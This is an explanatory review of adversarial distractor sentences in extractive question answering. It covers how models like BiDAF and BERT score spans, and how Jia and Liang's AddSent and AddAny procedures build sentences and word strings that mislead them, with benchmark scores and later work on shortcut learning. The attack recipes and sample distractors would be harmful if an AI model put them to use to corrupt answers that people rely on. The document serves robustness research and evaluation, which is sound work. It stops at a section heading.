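# Distractor sentences in reading comprehension: why extractive question answering picks near-miss answers, and what constraints on the answer do about it

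## How a reading comprehension model picks an answer

An extractive question answering system receives a question and a passage, and answers by copying a span, or continuous stretch of text, from the passage. These systems do well on ordinary text but much worse when the passage contains a sentence that resembles the question without answering it, because it names a different person, date or event.

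A standard example appears in Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). A Wikipedia paragraph about Super Bowl 50 mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, an ensemble of BiDAF networks (several copies of one neural network, answering jointly) correctly returned "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added one sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the rest unchanged: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The ensemble then returned "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence has the wrong event and the wrong number, which is a jersey number rather than an age.

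### Scoring the spans

A passage of n words contains n(n+1)/2 spans, so a paragraph of 100 words offers 5,050 candidate answers. Most models avoid scoring each one separately and score positions instead. Wang and Jiang (2016), in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, tried two designs. One picked the answer word by word, with no requirement that the words be adjacent. The other picked only the first and last words and took everything between them. The second found the exact answer to 61.1% of development questions, against 54.4% for the first. Its formula for the probability of an answer is

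p(answer) = p(start) × p(end given start)

Take the five-word passage "Ann left Rome for Paris" and the question "Which city did Ann leave?", with invented probabilities:

| | Ann | left | Rome | for | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(start) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| p(end given start at "Rome") | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| p(end), whatever the start | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

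The span "Rome" gets 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. A span that starts at "Paris" can only end there, so "Paris" gets 0.30 × 1 = 0.30. "Rome for Paris" gets 0.60 × 0.08 = 0.048. The model returns "Rome" because it has the highest score.

Many models simplify the calculation by treating the end as independent of the start, so they multiply the first row by the third. BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) described in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, works this way. "Rome" still has the highest score, 0.33, but "Rome for Paris" rises to 0.24 and overtakes "Paris" at 0.12, even though it isn't a sensible answer.

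*Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (Fajcik, Jon and Smrz, 2020) gives an example of such a merged answer, for the question of which atom bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima. The model gave a probability of 33.3% to a span running from "little boy" to "a fat man", the Nagasaki bomb, and 32.15% to "little boy" alone. Jia and Liang saw something similar with their added sentences. In 5.0% of the cases where such a sentence misled a single BiDAF network, the answer was more than 29 words long, which can happen when the network puts the end of the span in the added sentence but not the start.

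However, merging explains only a little of the trouble with lookalike sentences, and the larger error is choosing the wrong sentence. Fajcik and colleagues also trained models to score start and end jointly, with the independent scores as a secondary training target. On Jia and Liang's altered passages, this raised the share of exact answers from 47.0% to 48.3% for BERT, the language model they used most. Making the end depend on the start, as in the formula above, did not help on these passages (46.1%).

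BERT computes these probabilities in a typical way. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) starts from a network already trained on a large amount of general text. The network turns each word of the passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word, its context and the question. For question answering, the paper adds only two vectors, one for starts and one for ends. Multiplying the start vector with a word's vector (a dot product) gives that word's start score, and the end score works the same way. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 over the passage. To choose an answer, the model adds the start score of a span's first word to the end score of its last word and returns the span with the highest sum. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, adding them ranks spans in the same order as multiplying the independent start and end probabilities.

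*Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) still uses the same sum to find evidence in company filings, and limits each span to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words).

No step in this calculation tests whether the answer sentence, the sentence containing the span, answers the question. Any checking has to happen earlier, when the model computes the word vectors. Since the probabilities are shares of a fixed total, a span only has to score higher than the other spans, so "Jeff Dean" can be chosen without being a good answer.

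### SQuAD 1.1, exact match and F1

Most work on this problem uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) paid crowdworkers to read Wikipedia paragraphs, write up to five questions on each and highlight the answers. They asked workers to write the questions in their own words and disabled copying and pasting in the interface. The dataset has 107,785 questions on 23,215 paragraphs from 536 articles. In version 1.1, 87,599 of the questions are for training and 10,570 form a development set, on which researchers tune their models. A separate test set is hidden.

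Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer that is a span of its paragraph. This makes grading easy, but it also gives a model less reason to check whether a span actually answers the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) points out that a model can succeed by selecting whichever span seems most related to the question. In the original dataset, finding the right sentence was easier than finding the exact answer. The simple statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues published with the dataset found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, but only about 40% of its answers were exactly right. A distractor sentence, which someone adds to mislead the model, supplies a competing candidate that an ordinary paragraph often lacks.

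Two scores measure success. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words and the answer two, both of them in the reference. Precision, the share of the answer's words that are right, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer contains, is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is their harmonic mean:

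F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

EM for the same answer is 0. Development and test questions have several reference answers, and each score uses the best match, so both scores would be 1 if another annotator had marked "monsoon trough". People disagree about such boundaries often enough that the human score on the first release was 77.0 EM but 86.8 F1. The usual human figures for version 1.1 are 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1.

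"Jeff Dean" scores zero on both EM and F1. The merged bomb answer is useless but earns an F1 of roughly 0.24, because its about fifteen words include both words of "little boy". A gap between EM and F1 may reflect harmless disagreement over answer boundaries or useless answers like this one, and the average scores do not distinguish between these causes.

Both scores are also designed for copied answers, so they are a poor fit for language models that write their own sentences. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, discuss a question whose reference answers describe a round trip through all sites in Milan. A model that rewords this correctly gets an EM of zero. On SQuAD 2.0, the later version that adds questions with no answer, they measured 85.2 EM for Claude Opus 4.6 without task-specific training. The score rose to 92.8 when a second model checked whether the non-matching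 answers meant the same as the references. Training on the task raised the open model Llama 3.3 70B from 71.4 to 94.2 EM, above the 86.8 that humans score on the official test set. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format rather than from better reading.

### Returning no answer

A model built for SQuAD 1.1 returns a span for every question. To let it abstain (report that the passage contains no answer), designers have to give it another option.

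One way to let a model abstain is to add a "no answer" position to the passage. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) does this with BiDAF by appending one learned number to both the start scores and the end scores. The probability of no answer is the product of the start and end probabilities at that position, and the model abstains if this product exceeds the probability of the best span.

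The extra number matters because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If two words have start scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of −5 and −6 produce the same probabilities, even though both words look like poor candidates. If the model also has a "no answer" position with a score of 0, the first pair gets 0.67 and 0.24, and "no answer" gets 0.09. With the second pair, "no answer" gets 0.99.

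BERT's input begins with a special marker, and Devlin and colleagues treat a span that starts and ends at the marker as "no answer". The model returns a real span only if that span's score exceeds the no-answer score by more than a threshold τ, which they chose to maximize F1 on the development set.

The alternative is to estimate separately the probability that the question has no answer. In their 2018 experiments, Rajpurkar and colleagues had models abstain whenever this probability passed a threshold, again tuned on development data. They found that tuning the threshold worked slightly better than taking the most likely outcome, and suggest this may be because about a third of the training questions had no answer, compared with about half of the test questions. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 for both EM and F1, and any other response scores 0. Abstaining on an answerable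 question scores 0, so a lower threshold catches more unanswerable questions but also loses some correct answers.

Neither device specifically targets near-miss sentences. If nothing in the passage looks relevant, every span scores low and "no answer" wins easily. But a near-miss sentence produces a high-scoring span, which can beat "no answer" as well as other spans. In an example from Levy and colleagues, the question asks who John McCain is married to, and the passage says only that he chose Sarah Palin as a running mate. In a small hand-checked sample of unanswerable questions, their system wrongly answered 2 of the 14 where the passage contained such a distracting name or phrase, and 1 of the 26 where it didn't. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish it.

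### Overstability and oversensitivity

Jia and Liang classify the Jeff Dean error as overstability, in which a model gives the same answer even though an edit changes the meaning of the text. Here the network responds to a statement about Champ Bowl XXXIV much as it would to one about Super Bowl XXXIII. The opposite fault is oversensitivity, in which a model changes its answer even though an edit preserves the meaning.

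Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, illustrate overstability and oversensitivity with one short passage. According to the passage, New York has been the largest city in America since the 1790s, and Philadelphia had the most people in the 1780s. The question is which city in America was the largest in the 1790s, and the answer is New York. Changing "America" to "Canada" in the question leaves it with no answer in the passage, but an overstable model still returns New York. Rewording "1790s" as "the nineties of the 18th century" should not change the answer, but an oversensitive model may switch to Philadelphia.

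Questions from real users cause the same errors. For *DuReader_robust*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) collected questions from users of the Chinese search engine Baidu. One passage says that opaque amber costs two to four times as much as clear amber. When asked which is more expensive, BERT correctly answered "opaque amber", but when asked which has the higher price, it answered "clear amber". Across the paper's set of reworded questions, BERT's answer changed 22.7% of the time. That figure probably overstates the everyday rate, because half the rewordings had already changed another model's answer. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) turned such failures into general replacement rules, each of which changes a model's predictions on many inputs.

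Fixing one of these faults can worsen the other because of how models represent words. "America" and "Canada" occur in similar contexts and have similar vectors, while "1790s" and "the nineties of the 18th century" can have quite different ones. Replacing "America" with "Canada" may therefore change the model's representation less than rewording the date does, even though only the first edit changes the meaning. Training a model to ignore small changes in representation makes it accept Canada for America, and training it to react to them can make it reject a paraphrase.

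*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) measured this conflict on a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training BERT on sentences with words randomly swapped for synonyms reduced the success rate of attacks that used synonyms to change its prediction from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of attacks that swapped in an antonym and left the prediction wrongly unchanged rose from 56% to 63%. When training also pushed antonym versions away from the original sentence, both rates fell below those of ordinary training, to about 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms, though the synonym rate was still higher than the 11% from synonym training alone.

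In question answering itself, Zhou and colleagues found a much larger effect in one direction. On items reworded with synonyms, BERT scored 73.1 F1 after training on ordinary SQuAD questions, but 26.4 after training only on items whose meaning had changed. The second training set was extreme in having no ordinary questions, and Zhou and colleagues found that most of their models had learned to favor the "unanswerable" position. Training on a mixture of ordinary, reworded and meaning-changing items raised BERT's score on the reworded ones to 76.5, above its score with ordinary training. The same mixture lowered the score of an older network, Mnemonic Reader, from 67.0 to 63.6.

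## How distractor sentences are built and which models they fool

Measuring overstability requires many sentences that look like the question but do not answer it. Jia and Liang produced theirs with AddSent, which turns the question into a statement about something else and adds it to the end of the paragraph. They also tested three variants, AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon, which differ in the text they add and in how much access to the model they need.

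In earlier work on image recognition, researchers altered pixels by amounts too small to see, which changed a program's answer without changing what the picture showed. Text has no equivalent of an invisible change, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and automatic paraphrasing was not accurate enough to keep the meaning intact. Jia and Liang therefore left the original paragraph unchanged and added a sentence to it. The new sentence must not contradict the correct answer, so that a careful reader would still give the same answer. They put it last because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic, and because a sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

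### From a question to a distractor

Jia and Liang illustrate the procedure with a question about the American broadcaster ABC:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Original question | What ABC division handles domestic television distribution? |
| 1. Alter the question | What NBC division handles foreign television distribution? |
| 2. Choose a fake answer | Central Park |
| 3. Combine them into a statement | The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. |
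| 4. Repair and filter | Up to five edited versions of the statement |

Step 1 changes what the question is about. AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a collection of word vectors, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". If none of the 100 nearest words has the same part of speech, it uses the single nearest word. If no word in the question changes, AddSent leaves the paragraph as it was, because a statement built from the unaltered question could contradict the correct answer.

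Step 2 supplies a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, based mostly on the labels of CoreNLP, a Stanford program that tags parts of speech and recognizes names, and wrote one fake answer for each. For example, a person's name always becomes "Jeff Dean". CoreNLP tagged the correct answer to the ABC question as a proper noun but did not recognize it as a named entity, so the fake answer is "Central Park". Fixed fake answers are convenient for testing, but a model trained on AddSent's sentences can learn to reject them.

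Step 3 uses about 50 handwritten rules that operate on the question's grammatical structure. The rule for this example turns "what/which [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". Here the noun phrase is "NBC division" and the verb phrase is "handles foreign television distribution". The result is nonsense as a statement about the world, but it keeps, in order, four of the six words that followed "What" in the original question.

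The rules often produce awkward sentences, so in step 4 five crowdworkers independently edit each sentence, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the correct answer. This leaves up to five versions. If none remain, the paragraph again stays unaltered.

### Choosing a sentence or searching for words

AddSent tests the model on every approved distractor and keeps the one that gives the lowest F1. AddOneSent picks an approved distractor at random, without running the model. If a question has five approved distractors and a model answers correctly with four of them but completely wrongly with the fifth, its AddSent score for that question is 0, while its expected AddOneSent score is 0.8. AddSent therefore measures a model's worst performance across the available distractors, while AddOneSent measures its average performance.

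AddAny adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random words from a list of 1,000 common English words and replaces them one position at a time. For each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, runs the model with each candidate, and keeps the word that lowers the expected F1 most. Expected F1 is the average F1 of all possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and a completely wrong one 0.40, the expected F1 is 0.60. A new word that lowers it to 0.55 helps the attack, even though the model's top answer is still the right one.

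AddAny's search makes up to six passes over the ten positions and stops as soon as the model's answer has an F1 of 0. If three passes aren't enough, it adds four new random starting sequences and continues with all five. For a ten-word question, this can take up to 5,400 runs of the model. AddAny also requires the model's probabilities, whereas AddSent requires only its answers.

AddCommon runs the same search using only common words, without adding the question's words. Comparing the two separates the effect of repeating the question's words from the effect of any well-chosen string of words.

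*A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which both AddSent and AddAny text mislead BERT. The passage is about phlogiston, a substance once thought to explain burning, and the question asks what was absent from phlogiston theory. BERT correctly answers "Air". After AddSent adds a sentence in which a quality of "a engine" was "present" in the theory, BERT answers "engine". With the AddAny text "theory ? absent ? week ran we absent absent chief buoyancy", it answers "buoyancy".

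### Scores of the 2017 models

Jia and Liang tested on 1,000 questions sampled from the SQuAD development set. While designing the procedures they worked with two architectures, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single network and as an ensemble. The F1 scores were:

| Model | No added text | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
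| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 52.6 | 2.7 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 | 11.7 |

AddAny lowered the average F1 of these four models to 6.7, and AddCommon lowered it to 46.1. Words from the question therefore account for much of AddAny's effect, but common words alone lowered the average by about 30 points. AddOneSent requires no knowledge of the model. It adds a sentence written from the question alone and picked at random, which lowered the score of every model in the table by more than 29 points.

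Jia and Liang ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more published models to check that their result was not limited to two architectures. Across all sixteen models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. The highest score under AddSent was 46.6, from a single Mnemonic Reader network. They suggest that a layer linking distant parts of the paragraph helps this model find all the evidence for the correct answer, but they did not test this.

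Models' ordinary SQuAD scores were a poor guide to how well they handled distractors. The ReasoNet ensemble had the highest ordinary score, 81.1, but fell to 39.4 under AddSent. Combining several BiDAF networks raised the ordinary score by 4.5 points but did not improve the AddSent score.

### Comparing models with human readers

Jia and Liang gave the same task to crowdworkers and took the majority vote of three people on each item. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent. Most of the 13-point drop on AddSent has a cause other than distractors misleading people.

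AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of each item, and people make occasional mistakes on any text. Suppose a panel of three gets 5% of questions wrong through carelessness. If five such panels read the same unaltered paragraph, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Keeping only the worst panel would therefore make people look much less accurate even with no distractor. A trained model normally gives the same answer to the same input, so retesting doesn't lower its score in this way.

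AddOneSent is the fairer comparison between people and models because it gives each reader one attempt. On that test people lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen models lost about 29 on average, from 75.4 to 46.6. When people who had been right on the original paragraph went wrong under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four main models.

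### Validity and the kinds of change

The scores would mean little if the distractors actually answered the questions, so Jia and Liang read 100 randomly chosen cases in which AddSent had turned a correct answer by the BiDAF ensemble into a wrong one. One sentence was faulty because the procedure had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which did not change the meaning. Seven others had small grammatical errors but were still easy to understand, such as one saying that the Alaskan Archipelago "are made up almost entirely of hamsters". In 100 AddAny cases they found no text that contradicted the answer, as expected, since AddAny's strings have no meaning.

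This sample is a demanding test, because a distractor that actually answers the question is especially likely to produce a "wrong" answer and so appear among the failures. However, the "Islamic" case points to a weakness in the method. Words with neighboring vectors may name different things, like ABC and NBC, or nearly the same thing, and the procedure relies on crowdworkers to catch the near-synonyms.

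Jia and Liang also counted the changes in the distractor sentences from 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble. An entity name differed in 75 sentences, a number or date differed in 17, and 33 contained an antonym of a question word. The counts overlap because one sentence can contain several changes. Seven sentences had other alterations that crowdworkers introduced while editing. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

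These counts cover only the failures, so they can't show whether a changed name misleads models more than a changed date does. That comparison also needs the counts for questions the models still answered correctly. Names may be the most common change only because SQuAD questions contain so many of them.

The procedure also does not deliberately change verbs. Step 1 changes only nouns, adjectives, names and numbers, so the distractor keeps "handles" from the ABC question. A sentence such as "The ABC division of Central Park cancels domestic television distribution" would also be a near miss, because it has the right company and market but the wrong verb. AddSent produces such a sentence only if a crowdworker happens to change the verb.

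A good AddSent score is therefore weak evidence that a model checks what happened as well as who was involved. A system can avoid many of the distractors by comparing names alone. *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering* (Majumder, Samant and Durrett, 2021) did this to rerank BERT's answers.

### Whether distractors carry over to other models

AddSent selects its sentences against one model, but they also mislead others. The single BiDAF network scored 34.3 on sentences selected against itself and 40.3 on sentences selected against the single Match-LSTM, compared with 45.7 on randomly chosen sentences. Sentences that mislead one model are therefore more likely than randomly chosen ones to mislead another, which suggests that the models share a weakness.

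AddAny's strings transfer less well to other models. BiDAF scored 4.8 on strings built against itself but 57.1 on strings built against Match-LSTM, still 18 points below its ordinary score. Transfer was strongest between closely related models, with the single BiDAF network scoring 25.0 on strings built against the BiDAF ensemble. AddAny's extremely low scores therefore come from testing a model on strings found by querying that same model.

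### Later pretrained models

BERT and its immediate successors were pretrained on far more text than the 2017 systems before being trained on SQuAD. Their AddSent scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much pretraining alone helped.

Majumder and colleagues measured BERT at 89.4 F1 on the clean items, 40.9 with AddSent distractors and 54.6 with AddOneSent distractors. *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) reports similar scores of 39.2 and 52.6 with the two types of distractors. BERT's 40.9 appears barely better than the 2017 sixteen-model average of 36.4, though comparing these results with the 2017 scores requires some care.

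However, Majumder and colleagues counted only the 787 questions for which a distractor exists. Jia and Liang's averages cover all 1,000 questions, including the 213 whose paragraphs stayed unaltered. If BERT scores 89.4 on those 213, its score on the 2017 scale is

0.787 × 40.9 + 0.213 × 89.4 ≈ 51.2

This is close to the 51.0 that *QAInfomax* (Yeh and Chen, 2019) reports for BERT on the full set. The same difference in counting affects the older models. BiDAF scores 34.3 on the full set but only 21.4 on altered items in Majumder and colleagues' test, so the 2017 averages understate how much a distractor lowers scores when one is present.

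Larger models did better. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, tested RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but learned from roughly ten times as much text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, tested it again five years later and also used AddAny's strings. None of the models below had trained on distractor sentences:

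| Model | Ordinary F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 | Jia and Liang |
| QANet | 83.8 | 45.2 | 55.7 | Yeh and Chen |
| BERT-base | 88.5 | 51.0 | 63.4 | Yeh and Chen |
| BERT-large | 90.6 | 60.2 | – | Liu, Liu and colleagues |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 92.5 | 64.8 | – | Liu, Liu and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large | – | 72.3 | 79.3 | Liu, Cheng and colleagues |
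| RoBERTa-large | 92.4 | 77.7 | – | Liu, Xu and colleagues |

Models that scored higher on ordinary questions did not always score higher on AddSent. QANet, a 2018 network without BERT's pretraining, beat Mnemonic Reader by 5.3 points on ordinary questions but was slightly worse on AddSent. *QANet* (2018) attributes the model's robustness to its enlarged training set, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with this comparison. Larger pretrained models brought clearer gains, though RoBERTa-large still lost about 15 points on AddSent in the 2025 test, far more than people lost on AddOneSent.

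On the old AddAny strings, RoBERTa-large scored 90.7, less than two points below its ordinary score. Those strings came from searches against older models, and AddAny text transfers poorly, so the high score doesn't mean that word searches had stopped working. Liu, Liu and colleagues used a different method to run new searches against BERT-large and ERNIE 2.0, and again found meaningless strings that changed the models' answers. One string found for ERNIE 2.0 ends in "nor idea lighter quality", and the model answered "lighter quality".

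Small models remained vulnerable. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested two sizes of ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another network has replaced. The version with 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) fell from 85.5 to 68.9 exact match on AddSent, and the version with 14 million fell from 78.2 to 54.0. Jia and Liang's scoring would probably give larger drops, because it counts only the worst version of each question, while these averages appear to cover all 3,560 items in the released file.

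New distractors can be much harder than the released ones. In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) had GPT-3.5 write distractors for most of SQuAD by imitating a few handwritten examples. For a question about what Rudyard Kipling was an influential spokesman for, the distractor was "Robert Frost was an influential spokesman for oranges." Adding one such sentence to the end of each paragraph lowered the small ELECTRA model's F1 from 83.9 to about 29 and left its exact match score at 24.0.

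Some of that drop comes from weaker quality control. Marcus removed distractors that contained the correct answer, but did not have people check whether the rest answered the question in another way. In 29 of 100 errors that Marcus examined, the distractor had kept some of the question's nouns. One question asked what committees in the Scottish Parliament are, compared to other systems, and the distractor likened those committees to elephants. The comparison is absurd, but it does answer the question, and AddSent's human filter is meant to remove such sentences.

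## Why the lookalike sentence wins

A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 can score well without checking what a sentence means. The answer is usually in the sentence that most resembles the question, so training rewards matching words and answer types. The matching is also loose, because models represent words like "America" and "Canada" with similar vectors. Since every question has an answer in the passage, the model only has to find the best candidate and never has to decide whether it is right.

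### Matching words and answer types

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) proposed a simple rule for answering SQuAD questions: choose a span that has the type the question asks for and is close to words from the question. In one example, the question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage mentions building activity in palaces and churches, and a later sentence lists examples with dates, including "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". The rule can find this date because it is next to the church's name, without connecting the two sentences as a careful reader would.

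FastQA is a small network built around this rule. It gives each passage word two extra numbers, one for whether the word occurs in the question and one for how closely it resembles the question's words. Without these numbers, a basic version of the network scored 58.2 F1 on the development set. Adding the first number raised the score to 71.8, and adding both raised it to 74.9. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test set, compared with 77.3 for a single BiDAF network, which compares question and passage much more elaborately.

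Weissenborn and colleagues read samples of FastQA's answers and found that the rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors. They suspect that other models mostly learn the same rule, since those models have similar scores. Similar scores are indirect evidence, because two systems can reach the same score in different ways.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, measured how often word matching leads to the right sentence. For each question, they found the sentence that contained the most question words, ignoring word endings and common words such as "the". They then tested BiDAF on questions whose answer was in that sentence and on the rest:

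| | SQuAD 1.1 | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is in the most similar sentence | 76.3% | 65.7% |
| F1 on these questions | 80.6 | 58.2 |
| F1 on these questions, other sentences removed | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| F1 on the remaining questions | 66.4 | 35.5 |

On ordinary SQuAD, the sentence most similar to the question contains the answer about three-quarters of the time. BiDAF does more than look in that sentence, since it still scores 66.4 on questions where the answer is elsewhere.

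The AddSent results are harder to explain by counting shared words. In almost two-thirds of the items, no sentence shares more words with the question than the true answer sentence does. Yet BiDAF scores only 58.2 on these items, and removing the other sentences restores its score to 81.1. BiDAF must often choose the distractor even when it has no more exact matches than the true sentence, so something besides exact matches must affect the choice.

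Answer types narrow the choice further. BiDAF scored 44.6 F1 on SQuAD when given only the first four words of each question, compared with 77.2 when given the full question. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) tried a program that returns the first person in the passage for a "who" question, the first date for a "when" question, and so on. It scored 30.0 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, where BERT scored 75.6. Matching types doesn't protect against AddSent, because AddSent always supplies a fake answer of the right type.

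### What a model learns from easy questions

A shortcut is a strategy that gives the right answer to many questions without the skill they are meant to test. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a training set full of shortcut questions makes a model worse at harder ones. SQuAD has no labels showing which questions a shortcut can solve, so they built pairs of items that were alike except that a shortcut solved only one.

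They started with SQuAD questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where". They reworded each question by machine-translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English, and discarded it if more than a quarter of its content words still appeared in the answer sentence. The hard version of each item kept the whole passage. For the shortcut version, they kept the answer sentence but deleted any other sentence containing a name, date or place of the type the question asked for.

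One question asks when Luther graduated. In the hard version, the passage says that he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so the model has to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. In the shortcut version, 1506 is the only date left, so the model can answer without making that connection.

This gave 6,306 pairs for training and 766 for testing. Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF and BERT on one version of each pair, varied the share of shortcut versions from 0% to 90%, and repeated each run five times. BiDAF's F1 score on the hard test questions fell from 69 with no shortcut questions in training to 55 with 90%, while its score on the shortcut test questions changed little. Once shortcuts made up more than 70% of the training set, BiDAF no longer linked graduating to the degree and relied on the word "when". BERT scored higher overall but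 also got worse on hard questions as the share of shortcuts rose.

A second dataset used word matching as the shortcut. The hard version contained only a paraphrase of the answer sentence. The shortcut version also contained the original sentence, which shared most of the question's words. Both models showed the same decline.

Lai and colleagues also found that BERT learned the shortcut versions faster than the hard ones. When trained only on shortcut versions from the first dataset, it reached 90 F1 on its training questions after 250 steps, compared with 350 for the hard versions. The shortcut versions also required fewer units in BERT's last layer. With part of that layer blocked, 96 units were enough to reach 91 F1 on the shortcut versions, but the hard versions required 384.

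This suggests why a model might learn only the shortcut. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error over all questions. Once it has learned a shortcut that solves 90% of them, only its errors on the other 10% lead it to learn anything else. In the runs where 90% of questions had shortcuts, BiDAF improved quickly on shortcut questions for about 300 steps. Its score on hard questions then stayed roughly level for the next 800.

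However, BiDAF may have done worse partly because it trained on fewer hard questions, rather than because the shortcuts interfered. The training set was always the same size, so the version with 90% shortcuts contained only about 630 hard questions instead of 6,306. Training on those 630 questions alone would help separate the two explanations. The hard questions also test whether a model recognizes a paraphrase, whereas a distractor tests whether it rejects a close match.

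Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) studied something closer to the distractor problem in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* They trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share of counterexamples, questions for which a given shortcut produces the wrong answer. For word matching, these were questions whose answer lay outside the sentence that shared the longest sequence of words with the question.

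One shortcut Shinoda and colleagues tested was to look for the answer in the first sentence. Once counterexamples made up 70% of the training set, BERT did equally well on questions that this shortcut solved and questions it didn't. For word matching and type matching, a gap remained at almost every proportion of counterexamples. They conclude that adding counterexamples is not enough to stop the model from using these two shortcuts. But some of the gap may have another cause, because a question may be harder for any reader when its answer lies in a sentence less similar to the question.

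They also found that when all three shortcuts worked on every training question, models relied most on the first-sentence shortcut. That preference can't explain AddSent's success, because AddSent puts its distractor at the end of the passage.

### Similar vectors for different words

BiDAF compares vectors, so it can match a distractor to the question even when some of their words differ. It builds those vectors partly from GloVe's. GloVe learns a word's vector from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text, so opposites can end up with similar vectors because they fit into the same sentences.

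*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) gives examples from the GloVe word vectors. The nearest neighbor of "east" is "west", the five nearest to "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the two nearest to "British" are "American" and "Australian". On a standard list of 999 word pairs, GloVe's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings of similarity in meaning. Pushing apart the vectors of antonyms listed in WordNet raised the correlation to 0.52, and also pulling known synonyms together raised it to 0.58.

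AddSent exploits this weakness by replacing words with their nearest neighbors in GloVe vector space. Many models of the time took GloVe vectors as input, so they found these replacements especially hard to tell from the original words. Zhou and colleagues attribute overstability partly to such small changes in representation. Their explanation applies less directly to BERT, which adjusts each word's vector to its context and could in principle learn to distinguish "America" from "Canada".

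Giving a model better information about words does not help much by itself. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) took an improved BiDAF network and marked each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or antonym in the other. After ordinary SQuAD training, the marks raised the network's AddSent score only from 42.5 to 44.6 F1. Wang and Bansal attribute this to SQuAD having too few examples where relying on similarity leads to a wrong answer, so the network doesn't learn what an antonym mark means.

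### Scoring the Tesla question

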